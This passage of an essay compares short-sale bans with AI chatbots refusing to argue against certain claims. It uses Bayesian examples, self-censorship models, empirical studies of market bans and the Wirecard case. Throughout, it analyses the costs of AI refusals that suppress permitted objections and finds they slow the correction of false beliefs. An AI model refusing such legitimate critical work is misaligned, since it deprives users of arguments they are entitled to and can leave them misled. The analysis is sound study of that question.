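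A ban can even lower prices. Diamond and Verrecchia's traders care only about average profits, but Bai, Chang and Wang (2006), in *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints*, assume that all investors are rational and dislike risk. Some of these investors want to sell short to hedge other assets that would lose value at the same time as the share. If a ban stops them, there are fewer sellers and the price rises. Others want to sell short because they have private information that the share is worth less. If a ban stops them, everyone else becomes less certain about the share's value and will pay less for it, so the price falls. The overall effect depends on which kind of selling matters more.

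The model also produces sudden crashes. When informed investors want to sell only slightly more than they own, the ban keeps the price higher than it would otherwise be, much as Miller predicted. Past a certain threshold, they leave the market entirely, and the price no longer reflects any of their information. The remaining investors know that conditions are worse than that threshold, but can't tell whether they are a little worse or disastrous. The price therefore drops abruptly, without any major news, to allow for the whole range. Averaged over all these cases, the investors' expectations are still unbiased, but their uncertainty about the hidden information (measured by its variance) is a third higher than with free short selling.

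### What a reader can learn from silence

Miller's argument does not carry over directly to beliefs. Suppose 100 people's credence in a claim runs evenly from 0 to 100%, and only the 20 most confident speak publicly. They express an average credence of 90%, but the average across all 100 is still 50%, because the other 80 haven't changed their minds. Average credence includes people who don't speak, unlike a share price, which leaves out the views of people who don't trade. Silencing critics can therefore raise average credence only by affecting what other people conclude.

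Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how that could happen. Suppose a company claims that its new painkiller is safe for the heart, and 20% of such claims are false. Critics have an 80% chance of publishing a serious objection within a year if the claim is false, and a 10% chance if it is true, because they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose also that a year passes without an objection.

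Imagine 1,000 claims like this one, of which 200 are false. Critics who are free to publish will object to 160 of the false claims and 80 of the 800 true ones. That leaves 760 claims without an objection, and 40 of these are false. In symbols:

P(false | silence) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

Silence therefore lowers the chance that the painkiller claim is false from 20% to about 5%. An objection would have raised it to about 67%, because 160 of the 240 claims that draw objections are false.

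If a ban prevents all objections, all 1,000 claims go unchallenged, including the 200 false ones. A reader who knows about the ban learns nothing from the silence and still puts the chance that a claim is false at 20%. A reader who doesn't know about the ban assumes that critics would have spoken up if they had found a problem, so she wrongly puts the chance at 5%, even though her arithmetic is correct and she has heard no false statements.

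Most restrictions block only some objections. The table shows what a fully informed reader should conclude in different cases.

| Which objections the restriction blocks | Chance the claim is false after silence | Chance the claim is false after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 67% |
| One in 20 | 6% | 67% |
| Half | 14% | 67% |
| Four in five of the mistaken ones | 5% | 91% |
| All | 20% | – |

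If a restriction blocks half of the correct objections and half of the mistaken ones, those that get through are as convincing as before. Similarly, sales in Diamond and Verrecchia's market are equally informative with or without a short-sale ban. A restriction that blocks mainly mistaken objections makes the rest more convincing, just as sales in that market become more informative when the costs of short selling deter only uninformed sellers.

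The second row poses the biggest problem for the comparison with short-sale bans. If AI refusals prevent only one objection in 20, an unaware reader will be wrong by less than one percentage point. Anyone making the comparison would therefore have to show that AI refusals to argue against a claim prevent a large share of the objections people would otherwise have seen, not just that the refusals occur.

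The unaware reader's error can grow if a complete ban lasts. Suppose critics would have had a second, independent chance to find a problem in the following year, and again no one objects. Her estimate drops from about 5% to about 1%, while the correct figure is still 20%. In reality, the second year's search would probably repeat some of the first year's work, so her estimate should fall by less.

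A reader who suspects a ban where there is none will also be more doubtful than she needs to be, because she can't be sure that critics looked and found nothing. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a complete ban, for example, she should put the chance of falsehood at about 14% after a year of silence. Hidden restrictions on a few topics could therefore weaken justified confidence in other topics where critics are free to object.

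The effect of ending the ban depends on what readers learn. Suppose two independent critics publish serious objections on the same day. A reader at 5% who learns that her earlier reassurance was worthless should go back to 20% and then account for both objections, which takes her to about 94% in one day. If critics had been free to publish all along, she could have moved to 67% after the first objection and to 94% after the second. If the second critic only copied the first, though, she should stop at 67%.

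A reader who never hears about the ban will correct her view too slowly. After a single objection she reaches only about 31%, because she still treats the earlier silence as evidence for the claim. A hidden restriction can therefore keep affecting her beliefs after it ends.

These calculations assume that readers know how often critics find real problems and can draw the right statistical inference from silence. Most people don't know how often critics do, and many may draw no conclusion from silence at all. Readers who don't notice that criticism is missing can't misinterpret its absence, but they still miss the arguments that might have changed their minds.

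### Critics who silence themselves

Economists and political scientists have also modelled debates in which doubters keep quiet without any ban, because speaking would damage their reputations. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury (1994) describes how listeners try to infer a speaker's real commitments from what she says, and how she chooses her words with this in mind. If people who question a popular policy tend to have objectionable values, a decent person with the same doubts may stay silent to avoid being mistaken for one of them. As more decent people do this, a larger share of those who still speak have objectionable values, which makes the listeners' suspicion more accurate. Loury warns that when criticism becomes impossible, a group may pursue a disastrous course that many members thought unwise from the beginning.

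Stephen Morris made a similar argument mathematically in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, an adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing, but the decision-maker can't be sure that the adviser is unbiased. Morris's example is a social scientist who has evidence against affirmative action. If she reports it, the policymaker may conclude that she is racist and ignore her advice in future, so she may recommend affirmative action anyway. If she cares enough about her future influence, her advice contains no information.

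The policymaker in this model knows that an honest adviser might have given the same recommendation whatever the evidence showed, so he gives it less weight. He loses information without becoming systematically overconfident, much like the dealer in Diamond and Verrecchia's market. Loury makes a related point about large groups in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, writing that when many people censor themselves for the same reasons, "apparent consensus can lose its epistemic meaning." In the painkiller example, this is the difference between 5% and 20%.

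Timur Kuran's work suggests how suddenly such a consensus could collapse. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he tried to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. He argued that people who privately opposed their governments had pretended to support them, and that each would join the opposition only when enough others had. In one example, the first of ten people protests regardless, the second and third will join once 20% of the group is protesting, and the rest need between 30% and 100%. The protest stays at one person. If the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only 10%, she joins the first, which brings in the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Beforehand, an observer who could see only the protest could not have told the two groups apart.

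These models support the idea that silence can mislead, but they are weaker evidence that AI refusals would cause such silence. The speakers in Loury's and Morris's models stay silent because of what other people would think of them. A chatbot's refusal is normally private and doesn't damage the user's reputation, although it might make her think her view is disreputable. A chatbot that does help could also encourage self-censorship if it advised her to soften an unpopular argument. Much of this work also concerns political loyalties and moral disputes, where later evidence may never show who was right.

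Judging by these models, the painkiller example also looks optimistic about how often critics speak up without AI restrictions. In the example, critics object to 80% of false claims when nobody stops them. If many critics already keep quiet for fear of their colleagues, silence is weaker evidence that a claim is true, even when every chatbot will help.

### Predictions about belief

If AI restrictions behave like short-sale bans, false claims should take longer to lose support when AI systems refuse to argue against them, even if everyone knows about the restriction. A reader who knows that an objection may be missing still doesn't know what it is, just as Diamond and Verrecchia's dealer knows about the ban but not the bad news. More of the correction should come when official results or other hard-to-ignore evidence appears, and less from earlier criticism.

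Overconfidence, on the other hand, should occur mainly where the restriction is hidden. Telling people about the restriction should lower their confidence towards what the evidence supports. If informed people are just as overconfident as uninformed ones, something else is probably responsible, such as hearing only one side's arguments. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether users of AI systems can see the restrictions.

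People who know about a restriction might also become more cautious than their beliefs alone would justify. In Bai and colleagues' model, investors have unbiased expectations but pay less because they are uncertain. Similarly, a patient who knows that her doctor isn't allowed to discuss a drug's side effects may refuse to take it, even if she still thinks it is probably safe. Surveying patients only about how likely the drug is to be safe would miss this effect.

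Confidence should also fall more abruptly in restricted claims than in unrestricted ones. Hong and Stein's model suggests that this may happen when prominent supporters begin to waver, because others may then discover how many people already had doubts. A sudden fall proves little by itself, because a decisive experiment can discredit a claim overnight even if critics were always free to object. A useful test would compare restricted and unrestricted claims that faced similarly strong evidence against them.

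All these predictions are about one-sided restrictions. A two-sided restriction may slow learning, but it gives people no obvious reason to become overconfident in either side.

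## What did real short-sale bans do?

Regulators usually ban short sales during a crisis, so comparing a share before and during a ban mostly shows the effects of the crisis. Researchers need some way to separate those effects from the effects of the ban.

### Separating the ban from the crisis

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying the bans of 2008 and 2009, because countries acted at different times and restricted different shares. The SEC's September 2008 ban covered only financial shares and, after one extension, expired on 8 October. Japan restricted short sales of all shares on 30 October, and the restriction was still in force the following June. Sweden, Finland and Hong Kong imposed no ban.

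Beber and Pagano used these differences to study 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. If a ban has an effect, restricted shares should change more than unrestricted ones over the same dates, and the difference should shrink when the ban ends. The median gap between buying and selling prices rose by 243% for American shares under the ban and by 54% for other American shares, which went through the same crisis without one.

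This method assumes that the two groups would have moved together without the ban, which is doubtful for banks and other companies during a banking crisis. Beber and Pagano therefore also paired each banned share with an exempt one from the same country that had a similar price and market value, and followed both for 50 days before and after the ban began. The paired shares had similar trading costs until the ban began, after which their costs diverged. The pairing is imperfect because these countries banned short sales of financial companies only, so every exempt share belonged to a non-financial company.

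The bans also differed in strictness. In a "naked" short sale, the seller hasn't borrowed the shares she is selling and may fail to deliver them. Some countries banned only naked short sales, while others, including the United States, also banned short sales of borrowed shares.

### Trading became more expensive

A dealer might offer to buy a share at $99 and sell it at $101. The $2 difference is called the bid-ask spread, and an investor loses it if she buys from the dealer and immediately sells back. A wide spread also hinders price discovery, since an investor who thinks a share is 1% overpriced has no reason to trade if trading costs her 2%.

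Across all the countries with data, Beber and Pagano found that a full ban widened the spread by 1.98 percentage points and a naked ban by 1.28, compared with an average spread of about 4%. In stricter tests, limited to the 12 countries that restricted only financial shares, they estimated that a full ban widened the spread by 0.46 points after adjusting for daily changes in the whole market, and by 1.19 points when comparing paired shares. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but bans widened spreads in every test. When four countries lifted their full bans, spreads on the affected shares fell by 0.90 points relative to the shares they were paired with.

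In *Shackling Short Sellers*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013) used records of individual trades to compare 727 companies covered by the American ban with similar exempt ones. Short selling of large companies' shares fell by about 77%, and spreads across the whole sample widened by 0.35 points more than in the exempt group. The ban exempted dealers, so spreads probably widened because dealers no longer faced competition from other short sellers, which had kept costs down.

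The two studies disagree about which companies suffered most. Beber and Pagano found larger effects for small companies, whereas Boehmer and colleagues found almost none for the smallest quarter of companies in their sample, where short selling barely changed. Boehmer and colleagues point out that Japan and South Korea account for 62% of the days under a ban in the international data, and the United States for 1%. The international comparison of small and large companies may therefore partly reflect differences between countries.

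Spreads widened again in 2020, when Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned short sales for two months at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Short-Selling Bans* (Della Corte, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) compared shares in these countries with shares in 11 European countries that imposed no ban. The bans widened spreads by up to 0.13 points on average. The effect was 0.22 to 0.29 points for shares owned mainly by institutions such as investment funds, and too small to distinguish from zero for shares with few institutional owners.

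Della Corte and colleagues attribute this difference to who can still sell. Under a ban, a dealer knows that anyone selling already owns the share. If most owners are well-informed professionals, a sale is more likely to mean bad news, so the dealer protects herself by offering a lower price.

Some older evidence points the other way. Beber and Pagano describe a study of 111 countries by Anchada Charoenrook and Hazem Daouk (2005), who found more trading in markets that restricted short sales. Beber and Pagano consider trading volume a poor measure of how easy it is to trade, because volume often rose during the crisis while spreads widened. They also cite research on two American rules from the 1930s. A 1932 requirement that brokers get written permission before lending a customer's shares made trading harder, but a 1938 rule on when investors could sell short made it easier. Milder restrictions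 don't necessarily have the effects of a ban.

### Options, foreign listings and disclosure

Pessimists could sometimes get around a ban by buying a put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price and becomes more valuable when the share falls. The dealer who sells the option can protect herself by selling the share short, so the share price still reflects the pessimist's view. Beber and Pagano found that a full ban widened spreads by 2.14 points for shares without listed options but by only 0.67 points for shares with them. For naked bans, the figures were 1.40 and 0.33.

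This supports the idea that a ban does less damage when doubters have another way to act, but the figures are ambiguous. Shares with options tend to belong to large companies and are cheap to trade. Without a ban, their spreads were roughly 0.6%, compared with 4.2% for other shares. A full ban therefore about doubled trading costs for shares with options, while raising them by half for the others.

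There is also little sign that pessimists moved to options in large numbers. Boehmer and colleagues cite research by Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz, who found that trading in options on American financial shares changed little during the 2008 ban. Options remained available but became much more expensive to trade. The SEC had also told dealers not to sell short if they knew that doing so would help a customer bet against a share covered by the ban.

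Companies whose shares trade in two countries provide another test, because a ban in one country may leave the other market open. Beber and Pagano studied 126 foreign companies also listed in the United States. A ban in the company's home country widened spreads by 0.17 points at home and by 0.62 points in the United States. An American ban widened American spreads by 0.79 points but had no detectable effect at home.

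Most trading usually happens in the home market, so dealers elsewhere probably rely on its prices. If public debate works similarly, restricting the main forum for a claim could also hurt discussion elsewhere, while restricting a minor forum would affect only that forum. The evidence is limited, though. In 82% of the cases where these companies faced any ban, both countries had one, so the separate estimates depend on the other 18%.

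Many regulators also required investors to disclose large short positions, generally those above 0.25% of a company's shares. Beber and Pagano found that these rules narrowed spreads by 0.65 points across all the countries with data. Beber and Pagano suggest that short sellers trade less aggressively when others can see their positions, so dealers have less reason to fear trading with them.

Most countries with disclosure rules also had bans, though not always on the same shares. The United States and Canada, for example, required disclosure for all shares but banned short sales only of financial shares. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of disclosure from those of the bans, and the benefit of disclosure was only marginally significant when Beber and Pagano compared paired shares. Even if disclosure lowers trading costs, it may slow price discovery if scrutiny makes informed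 short sellers hold back.

### Bad news reached prices more slowly

Researchers can't directly observe how quickly a price absorbs information, so they look for signs of delay. If a price absorbs news at once, a share that does unusually badly this week should be no more likely than others to do badly next week. If the price absorbs the news gradually, the bad performance will tend to continue.

Beber and Pagano removed the part of each share's weekly return that movements in the national market could explain, then measured how strongly the remainder in one week was correlated with the remainder in the next. The median correlation was 0.082 without a ban and 0.101 with one, a small but statistically significant difference. If a share fell 10% more than market movements could explain, it would be expected to fall roughly another 1% the next week under a ban, compared with 0.8% without one.

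They also tested whether bans mainly delay bad news, as Diamond and Verrecchia's model predicts. For this, they measured how strongly each share's return correlated with the previous week's market movement, since a price that adjusts quickly should already reflect that movement.

| Sign of delay (median correlation) | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| With the share's own unexplained return a week earlier | 0.082 | 0.101 |
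| With last week's market return, after the market fell | 0.283 | 0.355 |
| With last week's market return, after it rose | 0.234 | 0.264 |

Reactions were slower under a ban whether the market had risen or fallen, but the slowdown was greater after a fall. The extra delay for bad news is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

These results are weaker evidence than those on trading costs because they do not come from paired shares. The bans also coincided with the worst of the crisis, when prices may have behaved oddly for other reasons. Some of the delay may come from out-of-date prices of shares that seldom trade.

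But other studies, using different methods and periods, reached similar conclusions. Bris, Goetzmann and Zhu (2007), in *Efficiency and the Bear*, compared 46 markets and found some evidence that bad news reaches prices faster where investors can and do sell short. Ian Marsh and Richard Payne studied Britain's 2008 ban and found that fewer trades in the banned shares carried new information, according to a review by Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez (2020), *What does academic research say about short-selling bans?* The reviewers work for the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members have an interest in more trading, but Marsh and Payne's study is independent of the reviewers.

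South Korea had one of the longest pandemic bans, lasting from March 2020 to May 2021. The Korea Capital Market Institute compared prices in the 120 days before and after the ban began and found that they became less efficient and more volatile, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reported that investors could not sell short most of the shares in a price manipulation scandal uncovered in April 2023. At the time, South Korea allowed short selling only for large companies. The manipulators may have wanted to avoid short sellers, but small companies' shares are also easier to manipulate because it takes less money to move their price.

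Averages over thousands of shares can hide a few costly mistakes, such as Germany's 2019 ban on short sales of Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year.

### Did bans keep prices up?

American financial shares rose when the 2008 ban began. On 19 September, shares on the original list gained 6.68%, while similar exempt shares gained 3.48%. This appears to fit what Edward Miller's model predicts when pessimists have to leave the market.

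But on the same day, the US Treasury announced its plan to buy troubled assets from banks, which would have raised bank shares even without a ban. The early draft of *Shackling Short Sellers* still concluded that the SEC had "probably achieved its unstated goal of artificially raising prices", as Compliance Week reported at the time. Boehmer and colleagues dropped that conclusion from the published version.

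Boehmer and colleagues had two main reasons to doubt that the ban had raised prices artificially. If it had, prices should have dropped back when short sellers returned in October. Instead, the formerly banned shares kept their lead and outperformed the exempt group by about 30% through the end of 2008. They also calculated that this outperformance was worth about $1.1 trillion, not far from the $700 billion initially planned for the rescue.

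The other reason comes from 62 companies in the sample that stock exchanges added to the list after the first day, including General Electric, General Motors and IBM. Many were industrial companies with a lending business, so the bank rescue mattered less to them. Their shares did not jump when the ban was extended to them, and while it lasted they did worse than similar shares it didn't cover. This test is also imperfect, because a company that asks for protection from short sellers may be revealing that it is in trouble.

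Outside the United States, Beber and Pagano found no sign that bans raised prices. Full bans had no significant effect on returns, and when they compared paired shares, returns were about 0.8 percentage points a week lower under bans on naked short sales. Their estimates for the American ban were positive but ranged from 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points a week depending on the method, so even this apparent exception is hard to measure. In Europe in 2020, average daily returns were almost the same with and without bans.

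Still, some evidence supports Miller. Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez cite a study of mainland China, where regulators lifted bans on selected shares. The prices of those shares fell, as Miller's model predicts, and also became less volatile. The results from Hong Kong are mixed. An early study found evidence of overpricing. A later one compared companies just above and just below the exchange's cut-offs for allowing short sales, and found that short selling did not push prices down. The later study is more convincing because companies on either side of a cut-off should be nearly identical.

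South Korea's most recent ban covered short sales of all Korean shares from 6 November 2023. The Financial Services Commission announced it in *FSC Decides to Ban Stock Short Selling Until June 2024* (2023), citing unusual volatility and illegal naked short selling by global investment banks. Critics saw the ban as an attempt to please small investors before the April 2024 election, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Short Selling Returns to a Battered Stock Market*.

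South Korea's main share index rose 5.66% on the first day of the ban, its biggest gain in almost four years (The Korea Times, *Korean stocks surge over 5% after gov't reinstates short-selling ban*, 2023). If the ban had caused a lasting rise, the most heavily shorted shares should have gained most. Two weeks later, those shares showed no clear direction, and about half of the 20 most heavily shorted were doing poorly (The Asia Business Daily, *5 of Top 10 KOSPI Stocks Show Lower Gains Than KOSPI*).

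The government extended the ban until 30 March 2025. Finadium's *Korea market liquidity expected to rise after end of short selling ban* reported that South Korean shares fell 3% when short selling resumed the next day. Japanese shares fell by about 4% that same day as investors waited for new American tariffs, so the South Korean fall may not have been a delayed correction, and it isn't good evidence about what the ban did to prices.

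### Can bans stop a panic?

Regulators usually defend short-sale bans by arguing that short sellers can push prices too low, especially during a panic. This is hard to check in a real market because nobody knows what a share is really worth.

In a laboratory, economists can control whether traders are able to sell short. In a standard experiment, participants trade an asset that pays an average of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and then becomes worthless. Everyone knows that it is therefore worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents in the last round. Without short selling, the price often rises far above the asset's value and then crashes. Haruvy and Noussair (2006), in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, allowed participants to sell short. Prices came down but did not settle at the asset's true value, and they often fell below it when participants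 could sell short in large amounts.

These experiments support the regulators' claim that short selling can cause underpricing. They also show that removing a restriction does not by itself make prices accurate. But participants in such experiments typically have little trading experience and no professional investors to compete with, so the results may exaggerate how often mispricing occurs in real markets.

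The SEC argued in 2008 that a share price that is too low can also harm banks, because they depend on confidence. Lenders frightened by the price may force a bank to sell assets cheaply, which makes the lower price correct. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulation in the European Union, made a similar argument about confidence in 2020. It supported Italy's ban partly because short positions in Italian shares had grown by about 22% in six days. That was a rise from 1.19% to 1.46% of the main index's market value, which is small compared with what ordinary shareholders could sell.

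Research on who sells during sudden price falls gives only limited support for banning short selling. Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez describe a study of large American price falls that quickly reversed, which suggests they had gone too far. Short sellers made these falls worse, but ordinary sellers contributed more. Britain's 2008 ban did not stop steep falls in financial shares. It reduced both buying and selling, leaving the balance about the same.

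The best evidence for bans is that shares under them had smaller maximum falls. Della Corte and colleagues measured each share's biggest drop from a peak to a later low in the month after the 2020 bans began. The drop was 3.1 percentage points smaller for shares under a ban, after adjusting for differences that existed before the ban. If a similar share elsewhere fell 20%, the one under a ban would have fallen about 17%. The reduction was about 4.3 points for shares with few institutional owners and about 2 points for those with many.

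Under the bans, extreme falls were smaller and the average return was unchanged, but typical days were slightly worse, with the median daily return 0.22 points lower. Della Corte and colleagues argue that this trade-off may be worthwhile when uninformed investors own most of a company, because their panic selling gives the market little information.

There are reasons for caution, since governments chose whether to impose these bans and might have taken other steps to calm markets. The European Central Bank also announced a €750 billion asset-buying programme on 18 March, which may have helped Italy, Spain and Greece more than countries with safer government debt. The researchers adjusted for the market's view of each government's default risk, which should correct for some of this. Their results were similar when they extended the comparison to two months, so the bans do not seem to have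 just postponed the falls by a few weeks.

The comparison of 46 markets also found fewer extreme falls where short selling was banned or rare. This goes against Hong and Stein's prediction that hidden pessimism makes crashes more common. The pattern appeared in whole-market returns but not in those of individual shares. The working-paper version of *Efficiency and the Bear* also reports that these markets had higher overall volatility. Countries without short selling differ from others in many other ways, such as how developed their markets are.

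Protecting share prices is only useful to a bank regulator if it makes banks safer. In *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (2021), Beber, Pagano, Daniela Fabbri and Saverio Simonelli tested whether the bans of 2008 and the later eurozone crisis did so. Financial companies under a ban became more volatile and more likely to default than similar ones without a ban. The researchers matched companies by size and risk, but regulators tend to protect the companies they are most worried about, so the bans may not have caused all of this difference. Still, the result does not support the claim that bans made banks safer.

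Christopher Cox, the SEC chairman who had announced the American ban, told Reuters on 31 December 2008 that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the commission would not do it again.

### An experiment with a milder rule

Researchers would learn more if regulators chose the affected shares at random. The SEC came close when it tested the "uptick rule", a 1938 restriction that stopped investors from selling a share short while its price was falling. Under Regulation SHO, the SEC ranked large companies by trading volume and suspended such rules for every third one, about 1,000 companies, from May 2005. The other companies served as a comparison group.

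According to Beber and Pagano, research on the suspension and later removal of these rules found no significant effect on share prices. The SEC abolished the uptick rule for all companies in July 2007. In *Unshackling Short Sellers*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008) found that short selling then increased markedly and trading became slightly harder. They found no evidence that the repeal destabilised prices or contributed to that summer's volatility. But the uptick rule only slowed short sellers down, so its removal is weak evidence of what happens when a ban stops them completely.

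Because the pilot was close to a random experiment, other researchers used it to study dozens of questions, from company investment to accounting practices. In one of these studies, Xiaohu Deng, Lei Gao and Jeong-Bon Kim (2020) concluded that easier short selling reduces the risk that a company's shares will crash, which would support Hong and Stein's theory.

Davidson Heath and colleagues challenged this practice in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023). Suppose the pilot had no effect on 100 outcomes, and researchers tested each one. At the usual 5% threshold, about five tests would appear to show an effect by chance. Each of those five might look convincing to a reader who didn't know about the other 95. Using a stricter standard that accounted for repeated testing, Heath and colleagues found that many published results from the pilot might be false positives.

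This means that a surprising result from the pilot needs support from other evidence, not that any particular finding is wrong. The evidence on crashes is already mixed. The problem is less serious for share prices and trading costs, which researchers examined first and have tested in many other settings.

### Established and disputed effects

Short-sale bans make trading more expensive. This is their best-established effect, and researchers have found it in the United States, across many countries in 2008 and 2009, and again in Europe in 2020. There is also good evidence that bans make prices respond more slowly to bad news, although the measured delay is modest and harder to separate from the effects of a crisis.

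Studies disagree about how bans affect price levels. Most studies of crisis bans found no lasting increase, but the Chinese evidence suggests that restrictions can cause overpricing in some markets. It is also unclear whether bans prevent the worst falls, because the encouraging results from 2020 have not yet been tested in another crisis. The claim that bans make banks safer has the least support.

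The evidence from real bans therefore gives more reason to expect AI restrictions to slow the correction of mistaken beliefs than to keep public confidence too high on average.

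## Do critics with something to gain find errors or spread them?

How much a delayed correction matters depends on what the critics had to say. A motivated critic looks for errors in a claim because she gains if people stop believing it. Short sellers are motivated critics, and so were the tobacco companies that disputed the link between smoking and cancer. The prospect of gain gives such critics a reason to investigate when nobody else will, but also a reason to exaggerate or invent errors.

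### Wirecard's critics and the German authorities

The German payments company Wirecard was under suspicion of money laundering from 2008 and of false accounting from 2015, according to the *Sondervotum* (2021), a dissenting parliamentary report by three German opposition parties, the FDP, Linke and Grüne. In 2016, two British short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, published allegations against Wirecard under the name Zatarra Research. Its share price fell but later recovered, and in September 2018 it joined the DAX, then an index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies.

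On 30 January 2019, the *Financial Times* began reporting on suspected fraud at Wirecard's subsidiaries in Singapore. By 15 February the share price had fallen 40%, from €167 to €99.90, and short positions had grown steeply. BaFin, the German financial regulator, suspected market manipulation.

Some of the evidence for this suspicion came from Wirecard. On Friday 15 February, Munich prosecutors emailed BaFin a sworn statement that Wirecard's lawyers had used to support a complaint, according to Reuters. The dissenting report says prosecutors passed on, without checking, an allegation that *Financial Times* staff had tried to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join in the negative coverage, and that Bloomberg was demanding €6 million from Wirecard to turn the bribe down. The main witnesses were a convicted money launderer and Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard executive who later fled.

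The following Monday, BaFin prohibited investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard until 18 April (*Wirecard AG*, 2019). BaFin had never before imposed such a ban on a single company's shares, and the price rose 13.1% that day, the broadcaster DW reported. Short sellers lost $450 million on paper in two days, according to *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million* (Celarier, 2019).

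Removing pessimists from the market may explain only part of the jump. A ban on shorting one company also suggests that the regulator believes the company and not its critics, and anyone who trusted BaFin could have bought shares for that reason alone. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the ban gave credence to Wirecard's claim that others were manipulating its shares. Unlike the unaware reader in the painkiller example, Wirecard's investors knew about the restriction, but they may have misinterpreted it. Users could make the same mistake if an AI company classed a disputed claim as misinformation, because they might assume that someone had checked it.

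Nobody had checked whether the allegations against Wirecard were true. ESMA endorsed the ban as "appropriate, necessary and proportionate" in its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019), reasoning that the falling price threatened confidence in the market if something other than real information about Wirecard was causing it. ESMA acknowledged that the press reports might justify some of the selling. It cited the timing of the articles and the short positions, and similar episodes in 2008 and 2016, as grounds for suspecting a coordinated attack. But the timing would look much the same if the articles were accurate and investors were reacting to them.

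BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped that investigation in 2020 after finding no evidence that the journalists had colluded with investors, Reuters reported. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the investigation of short sellers was still open in February 2021, eight months after Wirecard collapsed.

The auditor EY approved Wirecard's accounts again in 2019. KPMG carried out an additional audit and refused to confirm the accounts, but could not work out exactly what was wrong with them, according to Lothar Binding's *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020). In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably never existed, and it filed for insolvency on the 25th.

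The critics were right about Wirecard's fraud, but BaFin's short-sale ban can't be the only reason the fraud lasted so long. The ban expired after two months, and investors could then sell short for 14 months before the collapse. The auditors' approval, the threat of prosecution and the impression that BaFin had taken Wirecard's side probably did more to protect the company, though nobody can say how much sooner Wirecard would have failed without the ban.

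Politicians from several parties later criticised the ban. The parliamentary inquiry published its report in June 2021, and Matthias Hauer, a lawmaker from Angela Merkel's conservative bloc, said the finance ministry should have stepped in when BaFin imposed the ban. The FDP, Linke and Grüne called the ban unlawful and said it rested on invented facts, although they accepted that bans can be justified in a systemic crisis. Florian Toncar of the FDP said BaFin and prosecutors had "actively intervened on the wrong side", according to Bloomberg's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021). These critics also had something to gain, because it was an election year and the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was the rival Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor.

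ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review Report* examined the supervision of Wirecard's accounts but excluded short selling from its fact-finding, so it did not revisit the ban that ESMA had endorsed. Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that the report was therefore not a full examination of BaFin's actions.

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has argued in court that he was a victim of the fraud. In September 2026 the judges called that claim baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). They plan to deliver their verdict on him and two other defendants on 14 January 2027, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported.

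### How often short sellers find real fraud

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that misstated their accounts and later faced SEC enforcement. Short selling of these companies rose further and further above normal in the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, especially in severe cases. Where there was more short selling, misconduct came to light sooner and the false accounts inflated the share price less.

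Short sellers therefore often recognise fraud early. But a sample of guilty companies can't show how many innocent companies short sellers attack.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed it. They read roughly 800 news articles about each case and found 152 in which someone other than the company's management or board had brought the problem to light. Because short sellers usually prefer to stay hidden, the researchers also credited them with any case in which short positions had risen unusually far in the preceding three months.

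| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Even with this generous method, people other than short sellers exposed more than 85% of the frauds. Employees are good at exposing fraud because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas a short seller has to look for it in published accounts.

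Money still makes a difference to whether employees expose fraud. Under an American law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Most whistleblowers receive far less, and 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

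The categories also obscure how much critics depend on each other. Dyck and colleagues credit the exposure of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, to an article in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to MacKenzie's *More dumb money than at any point in modern history* (2018), a contact faxed that article to the short seller James Chanos, who spent a weekend studying Enron's accounts and became convinced it was losing money. He later tipped off a reporter at *Fortune*, whose work helped expose the company. Chanos doesn't appear in the statistics for that case, but silencing him would have deprived the reporter of a source.

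Some short sellers publish their accusations against companies. MacKenzie describes research by Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian on every report that a small group of such firms published between 2006 and 2011. The accused companies' share prices fell 8.2% on average on the day of publication, and after a year they were down 56.8%. If the reports had been mostly false, prices should have recovered. Investors reacted only when a report contained new evidence and the firm's earlier accusations had proved correct. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) likewise found no evidence that hedge funds' public statements during such campaigns were manipulative.

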